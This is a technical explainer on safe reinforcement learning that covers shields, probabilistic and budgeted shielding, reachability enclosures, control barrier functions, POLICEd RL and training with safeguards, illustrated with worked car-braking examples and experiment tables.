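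When a shield corrects an output, it may not be clear which output was intended. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller turns both lights green. The intended output may have been to keep only the farm road green or to turn both lights red. The shield of Bloem and colleagues corrects the output and tracks both possibilities until later outputs show which was right.

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields from circuits to reinforcement learners. A shield for traffic lights can set the lights directly, but a shield for a car cannot set the car's position, so it has to intervene before the car is going too fast to stop. They therefore added a model of the environment.

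### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks in 2017.

| Task | Constraint | Time to compute the shield | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Avoid walls and don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid | Avoid walls and a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | No violations, but some learners settled on a longer path than necessary |
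| Car driving around a block | Avoid walls | 2 seconds | No crashes, faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | Not given | No violations, similar score |
| Water tank | Don't overflow, run dry or switch the valve too soon | Under 1 second | Best policy found sooner |

The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Some of the faster learning came from the extra information in the shield's corrections. When the shield rejected the robot's choice, the robot could update its estimates for up to four actions at once instead of one.

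In the 9 × 9 grid, they also trained an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions. It earned less reward than both the shielded robot and an unshielded robot with ordinary penalties. This fits the later evidence that oversized penalties slow learning. But they compared only two penalty sizes, so a better-tuned penalty might have done as well as the shield.

The shields also had information that a real system might lack. In *Seaquest*, the learner saw only the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator.

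### Adding probabilities

The worst-case game is too strict for many random systems. If the brakes fail on 1% of attempts, as in the first section, the elimination leaves only the states where the car is parked.

A probabilistic shield instead calculates the risk of each action, which is the probability that the system ever enters the unsafe set if it takes that action now and follows the safest possible policy afterward:

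risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the probability of reaching each one, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from there.

To find m, the program starts with a value of 1 for every unsafe state and 0 for all others. It then repeatedly replaces each safe state's value with the lowest risk among that state's actions. The values rise towards the correct ones, so stopping early underestimates the danger. As a remedy, Goodall and colleagues describe running a second calculation whose values start too high and fall. The program stops when the two results nearly agree and uses the higher one.

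For a car with unreliable brakes traveling at speed 3, the risks are as follows:

| Free cells | Risk if it tries to brake | Risk if it holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 2.97% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 1.02% |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 0.04% |

The designer chooses a threshold, and the shield allows every action whose risk is at or below it. With a threshold of 5%, the car can hold a speed of 3 with 6 free cells, just as it could with perfect brakes. With a threshold of 1%, it needs 9 free cells.

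With 5 free cells, even braking has a risk above a 1% threshold. The shield still has to allow some action, so it commonly falls back on the least risky one, here braking.

### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

Suppose a car has to cross 100 junctions. At each one, it can wait until the road is clear, which is completely safe, or drive straight through with a 1% chance of a collision. The risk of driving through is 1% every time, because the calculation assumes that the car will wait at all later junctions. A shield with a threshold of 1% therefore lets it drive through all 100, and the total probability of a collision is

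1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Each risk is correct on its own, but the assumption behind it is false, because the car doesn't follow the safest policy afterward.

Ideally, a shield would keep the total risk of every policy below a chosen limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets the limit. With a limit of zero, the worst-case shield does both. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck, Macák and colleagues construct a Markov decision process (MDP) with only five states and prove that no shield can do both in it (*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, 2026).

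Their proof uses an example in which a coin toss sends a car down either the left or the right road. On each road, the car can stop or drive into a wall, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that crashes only on the left road meets this limit, as does one that crashes only on the right, but a policy that crashes on both roads does not.

Suppose the car is about to crash on the left road. If the shield stops the car, it interferes with the policy that crashes only on the left. If the shield allows the crash, it must prevent crashes on the right road to stay within the limit, so it interferes with the policy that crashes only on the right. Whether the policy is acceptable depends on what the car would have done on the other road, which the shield cannot observe.

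A designer therefore has to give up one of the two guarantees. Heck and colleagues describe an "optimistic" shield that assumes the policy would have acted as safely as possible on every path it didn't take. This shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but the total risk can exceed the limit. Their "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about those paths. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it was overly conservative in their tests.

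### Keeping the total within a limit

The simplest way to limit the total risk is to give the system a risk budget. In Goodall and colleagues' version, the shield allows an action only if its risk fits within the remaining budget. After each step, the new budget is the lowest possible risk from the new state plus any of the old budget the action didn't use.

With a budget of 5%, the car can drive straight through five junctions, using 1% each time, and then has to wait at the rest. Its total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

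In the example with two roads, however, a budget of 50% would block both acceptable crashing policies, because the car would still have that budget after the coin toss and driving into the wall has a risk of 100%. Goodall and colleagues also describe a more flexible method, in which the learner divides its budget among the possible outcomes before it knows which one will happen. It could allocate a risk of 100% to the left road and 0% to the right, for an average of 50%, which keeps the best acceptable policy available. This method gets around the theorem because the learner commits in advance to what it would do on the other road.

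Heck and colleagues instead learn a shield from the choices the policy proposes. The shield starts out strict, allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, the method checks the choices that the policy proposed and permits each one only if the worst total risk stays within the limit. They show that updating the shield after every step could let unsafe policies through, so the method waits until the episode ends.

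They compared this "online" shield with the strict one and with a shield that limits only the risk each action adds. The table gives results for agents optimized for reward without regard to safety. Each cell shows the total probability of failure, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task and limit on total risk | Strict shield | Limit on each action | Online shield |
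|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a device's power, 1% | 0%, 77% | 48%, 100% | 1%, 79% |
| Crossing a slippery corridor, 10% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
| Delivering by drone on a large map, 20% | 0%, 16% | 14%, 92% | 20%, 73% |

Limiting each action had unpredictable effects. In the power task, it blocked nothing and let the agent fail 48 times as often as the limit allowed. In the corridor, it was as restrictive as the strict shield. It did best in the drone task, where it met the limit and allowed more actions than the online shield, but nothing guaranteed that outcome.

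The online shield was the most useful of the three for guaranteeing a nonzero limit on risk. It handled at least 700 decisions per second in every task, which is fast enough for many uses. The strict shield is simpler when zero risk is achievable and acceptable for the task.

### TempestPy

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that few reinforcement learning projects use shields because the tools for computing them don't fit into the usual software. Their Python library, TempestPy, connects an existing shield-synthesis program called Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. Its workflow has six steps:

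1. The designer describes the system in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, including only features that matter for safety.
2. The designer specifies which states to avoid and, optionally, for how many steps.
3. Before training starts, Tempest calculates and stores the risk of every action in every state.
4. The designer chooses a threshold, which determines the allowed actions.
5. The designer writes a short function that translates each observation into a state of the model.
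6. During training, a wrapper around the environment applies the shield.

The number of steps to look ahead needs some care. In one example, Pranger and Könighofer look 15 steps ahead. For the car with perfect brakes, two steps would be too few. If it holds its speed at d = 5 and v = 3, it can delay the crash until the third step, so a two-step calculation would give this fatal choice a risk of zero.

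If the model includes other agents with unknown intentions, Tempest can treat them as opponents in a game who do whatever is worst for the learner. Events such as slipping still happen with the probabilities given in the model.

The workflow was tested in two small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In both, the learner received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for a violation. The unshielded learners had only this penalty to discourage violations.

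In the first grid, the learner had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, where it had a 10% chance of slipping in the direction of the tile's slope. Pranger and Könighofer tried shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With either shield, the learner kept some distance from the lava and earned high rewards early in training with only a few violations. The unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

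The few violations that occur with a shield are expected, because both thresholds allow some risk on each action. Neither threshold limits the probability of falling into the lava over a whole episode.

In the second grid, an opponent patrolled a fixed route, and the learner received an extra penalty of 0.01 for each step. The shield had a threshold of zero and was computed on the assumption that the opponent could move in the worst possible way. With the shield, the learner quickly found the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. Without it, the learner's reward stayed low and the opponent kept catching it.

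These experiments show that the shields worked, but they are a weak test of penalties. A penalty of 1 may have been too small, and Pranger and Könighofer didn't try larger ones. Suppose a safe detour in the lava grid takes ten steps longer than a risky route. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour reduces the value of reaching the goal by almost 10%. Falling into the lava lowers the learner's return by about 2, because it loses the reward of 1 and receives the penalty of 1. The risky route is then better if its chance of ending in lava is below about 5%. In the grid with the opponent, wandering for 100 steps lowers the return as much as being caught, before discounting, so a learner that hasn't found the goal has little reason to avoid the opponent.

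The tests also favored the shields because each shield's model matched the environment exactly. The software generated the model from the description of the grid. For most other systems, a designer would have to write the model by hand. TempestPy stores every state separately, which limits it to small models.

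## Synthesis for continuous positions and speeds

The elimination procedure for finite models works through a list of states, which is impossible for a real car because its distance and speed can take any value in a range. A program can divide the ranges into cells, but it must then account for every state in each cell, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 intervals per variable, a car with two variables has 10,000 cells and a robot with ten has 10²⁰. Without cells, each round of elimination can remove a smaller region than the one before, so the procedure may never finish.

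Methods for continuous states therefore describe whole regions with formulas. In this section, the car is d meters from the wall, moves at v meters per second, and still cannot reverse. Every half second, its controller commands an acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s². Slopes and wind change the actual acceleration by up to 1 m/s² either way, so the car can rely on only 5 m/s² of braking. Stopping then takes up to v²/10 meters, and the viability kernel is d ≥ v²/10. At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 meters. Few real systems have such a simple formula, so designers usually look for a smaller invariant set that they can compute.

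### Enclosing the reachable states

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a check that uses an invariant set computed in advance. On each step, the safeguard

1. computes an enclosure, which is a region containing every state the system could reach with the proposed action,
2. checks whether the whole enclosure lies inside the invariant set, and
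3. allows the action only if it does.

If the enclosure is larger than necessary, the safeguard rejects some safe actions, but it still never accepts an unsafe one.

One invariant set for the car is 0 ≤ v ≤ 10 with d ≥ 2v. If the car brakes as hard as it can, d falls by at most 10 per second and 2v falls by at least 10 per second, so d stays at or above 2v until the car stops.

A common shape for the enclosure is a zonotope. It has a center c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ called generators, one for each source of uncertainty. It contains every point

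c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, with each βᵢ between −1 and 1

Each side of the invariant set is a linear inequality n·x ≤ k. To test a side, the program only has to look at the worst point of the zonotope, where every generator pushes as far as possible towards the limit:

n·c + |n·g₁| + … + |n·gₘ| ≤ k

If every side passes this test, the whole enclosure is inside the set.

Suppose the car is at d = 20 and v = 8, and the policy proposes holding its speed. Half a second later, the center of the enclosure is d = 16 and v = 8. If the unknown part of the acceleration stays constant during the step, it changes the distance by up to 0.125 m and the speed by up to 0.5 m/s, so there is one generator, (−0.125, 0.5). The side d ≥ 2v is the same as −d + 2v ≤ 0, which makes n = (−1, 2). The left side of the test is then

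−16 + 16 + |0.125 + 1| = 1.125

This is above 0, so the safeguard blocks the action. If the car brakes at 1 m/s² instead, the center is d = 16.125 and v = 7.5. The total is then exactly 0, so the safeguard allows the action.

Holding speed was safe, because in the worst case it leaves the car at 8.5 m/s with 15.875 m of road, and stopping takes only 7.2 m. The safeguard blocked it because the straight side of the set excludes much of the curved kernel. At 10 m/s, the set requires 20 m of road, while the kernel requires only 10 m. Replacing d ≥ 2v with two sides, d ≥ v and d ≥ 2v − 5, reduces the set's requirement to 15 m, and holding speed then passes the test. More sides would follow the curve more closely but take longer to compute and check.

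The car is always closest to the wall at the end of a step. Other systems may leave the safe region and return within one step, so their enclosures must cover the whole step.

### The cost of computing the kernel itself

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the whole kernel instead of a smaller set inside it. It gives each state a value equal to the system's smallest future distance from the unsafe set under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. For the car, the value is d − v²/10, and the kernel contains the states where this is at least 0. For most systems, a program has to find the values by solving a partial differential equation numerically, usually on a grid.

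With the grid, the number of cells again becomes a problem. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, even on graphics processors. With ten variables and 100 grid points for each, the program would need 10²⁰ values. By comparison, moving a zonotope with 50 generators one step forward through a ten-variable linear model takes about 5,000 multiplications.

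That comparison makes the zonotope look better than it is, because the zonotope check assumes that someone has already found an invariant set. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the enclosure must also grow to cover the linear model's error. Hamilton-Jacobi methods therefore suit systems with only a few variables best, where they avoid excluding safe states.

### Finding a plan that ends safely

A predictive safety filter can work with a much smaller invariant set, because it looks for a whole plan on each step. Yin and colleagues give the standard version for linear systems. The filter searches for a sequence of N actions such that

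- the first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed,
- every predicted state and action respects the constraints, and
- the last state is in a known invariant set.

The system carries out only the first action of each plan, and the filter then plans again. Krasowski and colleagues explain that if the filter finds no plan at a later step, it can continue with the rest of the previous one.

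For the car, the final set can be every parked state in front of the wall. At d = 20 and v = 8, the filter can hold speed for one step and then brake. Braking takes 1.7 seconds in the worst case, so the plan needs five half-second actions, one to hold speed and four to brake. A filter that planned only three actions ahead would not find this plan and would brake unnecessarily.

Solving an optimization problem at every step can take a lot of computing time. Yin and colleagues add that this time is unpredictable, which is a problem for a controller that must respond every half second.

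### Proving a safe rule with symbols

A proof can also cover infinitely many states without a grid or an enclosure. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build shields from such proofs, using a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their main example is a train that must stop before a given point, which is essentially the same problem as the car and the wall.

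In the simplest version, the train either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A, and it can choose again after at most T seconds. The shield allows acceleration only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d

The first two terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. With v = 10, A = 2, B = 5 and T = 0.5, the total is 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 m. The proof shows that if d ≥ v²/(2B) holds at the start, it still holds after every decision. The proof covers all positive values of A, B and T, so the shield only has to check one inequality while the train is running. However, an expert has to supply the rule and the invariant, and may have to guide the theorem prover through part of the proof.

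A fixed worst-case model can make such a shield very cautious. Feng and colleagues therefore let it tighten its model as it gathers measurements. Suppose the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, which together give a guaranteed braking rate:

guaranteed braking = (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

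If B is 5, θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.5, the guaranteed rate is 2.5 m/s², and stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 m. If measurements later raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the bound on φ to 0.1, the rate rises to 4.4 m/s² and the distance falls to 11.4 m. The proof requires that better bounds can only add states to the safe set.

Because measurements are noisy, every new bound has some chance of being wrong. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², a bound based on one measurement needs a margin of 0.95 m/s² to keep that chance at one in a million. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the margin to 0.095 m/s².

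The designer sets a limit on the sum of these chances. A limit of one in 100,000 would allow ten such updates. After that, the bounds stay fixed, and the guarantee still holds. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever violating the constraint is no higher than the limit, provided that the real system fits the form of the model.

The agent can learn when to spend the budget and how much weight to give each measurement, but the proof also requires it to decide both before seeing the measured values. Otherwise, it could keep only the most favorable values, and its bounds would be too optimistic.

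Feng and colleagues extend the method to a track whose unknown slope varies from place to place. If the slope can change only gradually, a measurement at one point also bounds the slope nearby. The bound loosens with distance from that point.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is at least 0 inside an invariant set and negative outside it. The safeguard limits how quickly h can fall:

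rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh, where κ is a positive constant. h can fall quickly far from the edge of the set, but it cannot fall at the edge. If h starts above 0, it can approach 0 but never reach it.

Krasowski and colleagues give the condition for systems in which the state changes at the rate m(s) + b(s)a, where s is the state and a is the action:

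∇h(s)·(m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s))

The gradient ∇h(s) measures how h changes with each state variable. Once the state is known, only a is free, so the condition is a linear inequality, w·a ≥ c. The safeguard finds the nearest allowed action by solving

minimize ‖a − a_policy‖² subject to w·a ≥ c

This is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. With one inequality and no other limits on the action, the solution is

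a = a_policy + max(0, c − w·a_policy) × w/‖w‖²

In a simpler, one-dimensional case, the controller sets the car's speed u directly, so the distance d is the only state variable. If h = d, then h changes at rate −u, and with κ = 0.5 the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5d.

Suppose the policy outputs 8 m/s at d = 10. The quadratic program minimizes (u − 8)² subject to u ≤ 5, so the safeguard lowers the speed to 5 m/s. The formula gives the same answer. With w = −1 and c = −5, the policy's action gives wu = −8, which is 3 below c, so u = 8 − 3 = 5. At d = 20, the limit is 10 m/s, so the safeguard doesn't change the policy's action.

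The proof assumes that the controller updates continuously. Suppose it updates every half second instead. A car at d = 10 that holds 5 m/s moves to d = 7.5 before the next update, which is safe. But with κ = 3, the limit at d = 10 would be 30 m/s, and the car could cover 15 m before the next update. For half-second updates, κ must be no more than 2.

The original car, whose controller sets its acceleration, needs a different h. If h = d, its rate of change is −v, which the current action cannot affect. The function h = d − v²/10 works because braking changes it immediately. Leaving out slopes and wind, and with braking limited to 5 m/s², the condition is

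a ≤ 5(κh/v − 1)

At d = 20 and v = 10, h is 10. With κ = 0.5, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, but with κ = 1 it can hold its speed. The designer still has to tune κ, but here it affects how early the safeguard acts, not whether the car is safe in the continuous model. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, the condition requires braking at 5 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. If it required more, the quadratic program would have no solution.

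This example was easy because the kernel's formula provided h. Yin and colleagues say that constructing a valid barrier function requires much manual work and restrictive assumptions, and Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles make it particularly hard. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) develops an acceleration-based quadratic program of this kind for running learned policies on real robots.

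### Building the constraint into the policy

All of these safeguards run alongside the policy and correct its actions. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) instead trains a policy that, once trained, keeps the system safe without a safeguard.

Their constraint has the form y ≤ y_max, where y is a weighted sum of the state variables. They define a buffer next to the unsafe set that contains every state with y between y_max − r and y_max. The system has to pass through this buffer before it can violate the constraint, so it stays safe if y never rises inside the buffer.

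An ordinary neural network would be difficult to check at the infinitely many states in the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues therefore make the network affine there, so that each output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. Their networks use units such as ReLUs, which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is affine wherever no unit switches between these two modes. An existing algorithm called POLICE adjusts each layer so that no unit switches inside the buffer. Training still determines the constant and the weights.

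The proof also needs a number ε, which measures how far the dynamics depart from affine. Some affine formula must predict the rate of change of y from the state and action, with an error of at most ε throughout the buffer. It is then enough to check the corners:

1. At each corner, the policy must make y change at a rate of −2ε or lower.
2. The formula's error is at most ε, so its prediction at each corner is −ε or lower.
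3. Because the policy is affine, the prediction is an affine function of the state. Every state in the buffer is a weighted average of the corners, so the prediction is −ε or lower everywhere in the buffer.
4. The true rate is at most ε above the prediction, so it is 0 or lower everywhere in the buffer.

If the network were not affine, it could pass at every corner and still be unsafe in the middle.

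The designer doesn't need the equations of motion, only a simulator or robot to sample from. From the samples, the designer estimates ε and how far y can rise in one step. The buffer must be at least as wide as that rise, or the system could jump over it. For the car that sets its speed directly, a top speed of 8 m/s and half-second steps require a buffer of 4 m. Inside the buffer, the car can never move closer to the wall, whereas the barrier function would let it approach slowly.

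The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics, a single affine constraint and actions that directly affect the rate of change of y. Bouvier (2024) warns in *An Overview of "POLICEd RL"* that the guarantee fails if the estimate of ε is too low, which can happen if the samples miss the worst states. An estimate that is too high makes the corner condition harder to meet.

The number of corners can also be a problem. A box has 16 corners in 4 dimensions, 1,024 in 10, and more than a billion in 30.

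### The POLICEd RL experiments

Bouvier and colleagues first trained a simulated cart to balance a pole. When the pole was in a buffer between 0.1 and 0.2 radians to one side, it was not allowed to swing further that way. They ran their method and ordinary PPO five times each, with the same training procedure and penalties. Both methods reached the maximum reward. The POLICEd policy met the required condition throughout the buffer by episode 1,180, but the PPO policy never did.

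The second test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target without entering a forbidden region. It compared the POLICEd version, trained with the standard algorithm TD3, against TD3 alone, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), and PPO-Barrier, which learns a barrier function. The table shows the results over 500 test episodes.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Reached the target without a violation | Average reward |
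|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd, with penalty | 100% | 93.4% | −16.2 |
| POLICEd, no penalty in training | 41.6% | 41.6% | −70.1 |
| TD3, with penalty | 28.4% | 12.0% | −45.2 |
| TD3, no penalty in training | 53.4% | 48.8% | −45.7 |
| CPO | 89.9% | 2.0% | −96.7 |
| PPO-Barrier | 86.2% | 86.2% | −41.3 |

Only the POLICEd policy had no violations, and it also earned the highest reward. Bouvier and colleagues claim a 40% margin in reaching the target safely, but the table shows the policy leading PPO-Barrier by only about 7 percentage points. CPO avoided most violations but almost never reached the target, much like the learners that stopped attempting the task when the penalty was too large.

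An affine network is not safe by itself. The version trained without a penalty entered the forbidden region in more than half of its episodes, because nothing in training pushed the network towards safe actions at the corners. The method therefore still relies on a penalty during training. Its advantage is that the designer can check at the corners whether the penalty worked. Training may never produce a network that passes this check, although Bouvier reports no such failure in the experiments. The learner can also violate the constraint before it passes.

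The penalty may have been poorly chosen, since TD3 had more violations with it than without it. A better-tuned penalty might have made the comparison closer.

### When actions set acceleration

The original method cannot guarantee a constraint on position if the actions set acceleration, because its buffer then contains irrecoverable states. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) handles this case by giving the buffer a sloped edge. The "relative degree" is the number of times one must differentiate the constrained quantity before the action appears. For a position constraint, it is 1 if actions set speed and 2 if they set acceleration.

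The buffer now limits speed as well as position, and the speed limit falls to 0 at the constraint. For the car, suppose the buffer is 20 m deep and the fastest permitted speed at its outer edge is 10 m/s. The ratio of the two is β = 10/20 = 0.5, and the speed limit is

v ≤ βd = 0.5d

This is the same line as d ≥ 2v, the side of the invariant set in the zonotope example. To stay below it, the policy must satisfy

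a ≤ −βv

The car therefore brakes at 5 m/s² when its speed is 10 m/s, and at 2.5 m/s² when its speed is 5 m/s. Its speed decays exponentially, and the car never quite reaches the wall. As before, the policy is affine in the buffer and only the corners need checking. Nonlinear dynamics require an extra margin of 2ε.

The guarantee covers only trajectories that enter the buffer below the sloped edge, and only while the other state variables stay within the buffer's limits. A car that arrives at 12 m/s has no guarantee, even though it could stop in 14.4 m.

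Bouvier and colleagues tested this version on the pole and on a simulated space shuttle landing. The pole had to stay within 0.2 radians of vertical. In their plots, none of the POLICEd trajectories that entered the buffer crossed this limit, but some of the ordinary PPO trajectories did.

The shuttle started at a height of 500 feet and a speed of 300 to 400 feet per second. To land softly, it had to slow its descent to at most 6 feet per second. The POLICEd policy landed softly in the plotted runs, while the PPO policy hit the ground too fast. The shuttle's only control is its angle of attack, which affects the motion nonlinearly, so the standard barrier condition does not apply directly.

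These tests illustrate the theorem but provide little evidence of how the method compares with other safeguards, because the only baseline was ordinary PPO and the results are trajectory plots without violation rates.

### What a learned certificate proves

A safety certificate, such as a barrier function, is a function or set that, if it meets certain conditions at every state, proves a policy safe. When no one can construct a certificate by hand, a neural network can learn one from data, but it may meet the conditions at every training state and not at the states between them. PPO-Barrier learned a certificate this way, and its policy still violated the constraint in 13.8% of the robot arm's test episodes. Bouvier and colleagues also point out that as violations become rare, the network gets fewer examples from which to correct its remaining errors.

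Yin and colleagues try to get a proof after learning. They start from the quadratic program in a predictive safety filter and replace the parts that normally come from the model with learned parameters. PPO trains these parameters using a reward with five terms:

- a fixed penalty for each violation,
- a penalty for changing the proposed action,
- a bonus for leaving it almost unchanged,
- a bonus for each step survived, and
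- a penalty if the episode ends early because of a violation.

The designer has avoided building a model for training, but now has five weights to choose.

The learned filter still has the structure of a quadratic program, which makes it possible to prove safety for linear systems. The proof requires solving a second optimization problem, over every state in the safe set and every action the policy might propose, to find the next state that is worst in terms of leaving the set. If even that state is inside the set, a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

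This search requires the linear model, which training did not. The search is also nonconvex, so an ordinary solver can settle on a case that looks worst and miss a more dangerous one. A proof requires a solver that can rule out anything worse. The theorem also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic program exactly, whereas a typical training setup stops after ten iterations. To use the proof, a designer therefore has to run the quadratic program's solver until it converges. Yin and colleagues report that the filter outperformed a conventional predictive filter and an ordinary neural network in simulation.

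## Training a policy with the safeguard in place

After a program computes a list of the safe actions in each state, the designer has to decide how to apply the list to the learner's choices and what the learner should record when the safeguard overrules it. These decisions don't affect safety while the safeguard is running, but they do affect how well the policy learns and what it does if someone later removes the safeguard.

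### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort safeguards by how they change the action:

- Masking removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses.
- Replacement swaps a forbidden choice for a safe action, which can be a random allowed action or the output of a backup controller.
- Projection swaps a forbidden choice for the nearest allowed action.

At d = 5 and v = 3, all of these make the car brake, because braking is the only allowed action. They differ at d = 5 and v = 2, where the car may brake or hold its speed but not speed up. Suppose the policy would speed up 50% of the time, hold its speed 30% of the time and brake 20% of the time. The safeguard changes those shares as follows:

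| Method | Holds speed | Brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement with a random allowed action | 55% | 45% |
| Replacement with braking | 30% | 70% |
| Projection | 80% | 20% |

Masking keeps the 3-to-2 ratio between the policy's probabilities for the allowed actions. Projection replaces each forbidden action with one at the edge of the allowed set, so the learner tries actions at the edge far more often than those inside it.

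Masking needs the full list of allowed actions in every state and a learning algorithm that can use it. This is easy with a few discrete actions. Pranger and Könighofer's software gives the learner a yes or no for each action at every step. An algorithm that estimates action values must also ignore forbidden actions when it estimates the value of the next state. From d = 8 and v = 3, holding speed earns 1 and leads to d = 5, where the car has to brake and can earn 1.54 more. Holding speed at d = 8 is therefore worth about 2.4. If the network wrongly values holding speed at d = 5 at 2.5 and the update uses that number, the estimate at d = 8 becomes 3.25. The mask never lets the car hold speed at d = 5, so the car never collects the experience that would correct the mistake.

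Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues propose a version that squeezes the policy's full range of actions into the allowed range, but both ranges must have the same center. For a car whose acceleration can range from −6 to 2 m/s², the center is −2. Close to the wall, only hard braking is safe, so no allowed range has that center.

To replace an unsafe action, the safeguard only has to check the proposed action and have one safe alternative available. The computation required doesn't have to grow with the number of actions, and the learning algorithm can stay unmodified. If the learner estimates a value for each action, the safeguard can substitute the allowed action with the highest estimate, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

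Projection requires an optimization problem that always has a solution and a measure of distance between actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could make the problem unsolvable, so projection needs a fallback. They also found that an action at the edge of the allowed set often leaves few allowed actions on the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can then leave the policy with almost no choice.

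### What the learner records after a correction

After each step, the learner stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Suppose the policy proposes holding speed at d = 5 and v = 3, and the shield brakes instead. The car moves to d = 3 at speed 2 and earns 2/3. The designer can choose which action goes into the record, and whether to subtract a small penalty for the correction, here 0.1:

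| What the learner records | What it learns about d = 5, v = 3 |
|---|---|
| Its own action, "hold" | Holding is worth 1.54, the same as braking |
| Its own action, with the penalty | Holding is worth 1.44, less than braking |
| The executed action, "brake" | Braking is worth 1.54; nothing about holding |
| Both "hold" with the penalty and "brake" | Holding is worth 1.44 and braking 1.54 |

Recording "hold" without a penalty accurately represents an environment that includes the shield. In that environment, the car has no incentive to stop proposing to hold its speed.

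Recording "brake" describes the physics accurately. But if the network's initial guess for holding speed is above 1.54, the policy can keep proposing holding speed, because the corrections never lower that guess.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, which estimates values, on the executed action. This suits off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which can learn from actions that something else chose. It suits PPO less well, because PPO assumes that its current policy chose the recorded actions. If that policy brakes only 1% of the time at d = 5 and v = 3, but the recorded action there is always braking, a basic policy update gives braking 100 times the weight it should have.

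### A benchmark of the options

In an early study, Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane. They used TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, with ten random seeds for each setup. All the safeguards used the same precomputed safe set.

The learners without a safeguard still had violations after training converged, while those with any safeguard had none. On the quadrotor task, replacement with random allowed actions earned the most reward, averaged over the algorithms. It also changed the policy's action on a smaller share of steps than projection did.

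The results also depended on which action was recorded. For both replacement and projection, recording the policy's own action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The reward was even higher than the average for learners without a safeguard. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, particularly for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. They recommend using the penalty where possible and recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

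These tasks favor safeguards because the target position is in the middle of the safe set, so a policy that does the task well rarely needs correcting. The ranking might be different for a robot that has to work close to an obstacle.

The correction penalty is much easier to set than a crash penalty. The car's crash penalty had to exceed about 1.2 to make the best policy safe. With the shield in place, any positive correction penalty, even 0.1, makes braking better than proposing to hold speed. The best safe plan never triggers the penalty, so its return stays the same. A badly chosen penalty can still slow learning or teach the policy to stay too far from the limit, but it can't make the car hit the wall, because safety no longer depends on it.

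### Whether a safeguard lowers the final performance

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a safeguard need not reduce long-run performance. They assume a perfect filter, which, like the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, never blocks an action unnecessarily, so the best safe policy remains available. They show that any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems also converges with the filter in place, and that an optimal policy under the filter performs as well as the best safe policy. The result holds only if the same filter stays on after training. A filter based on a smaller safe set can exclude the best safe policy.

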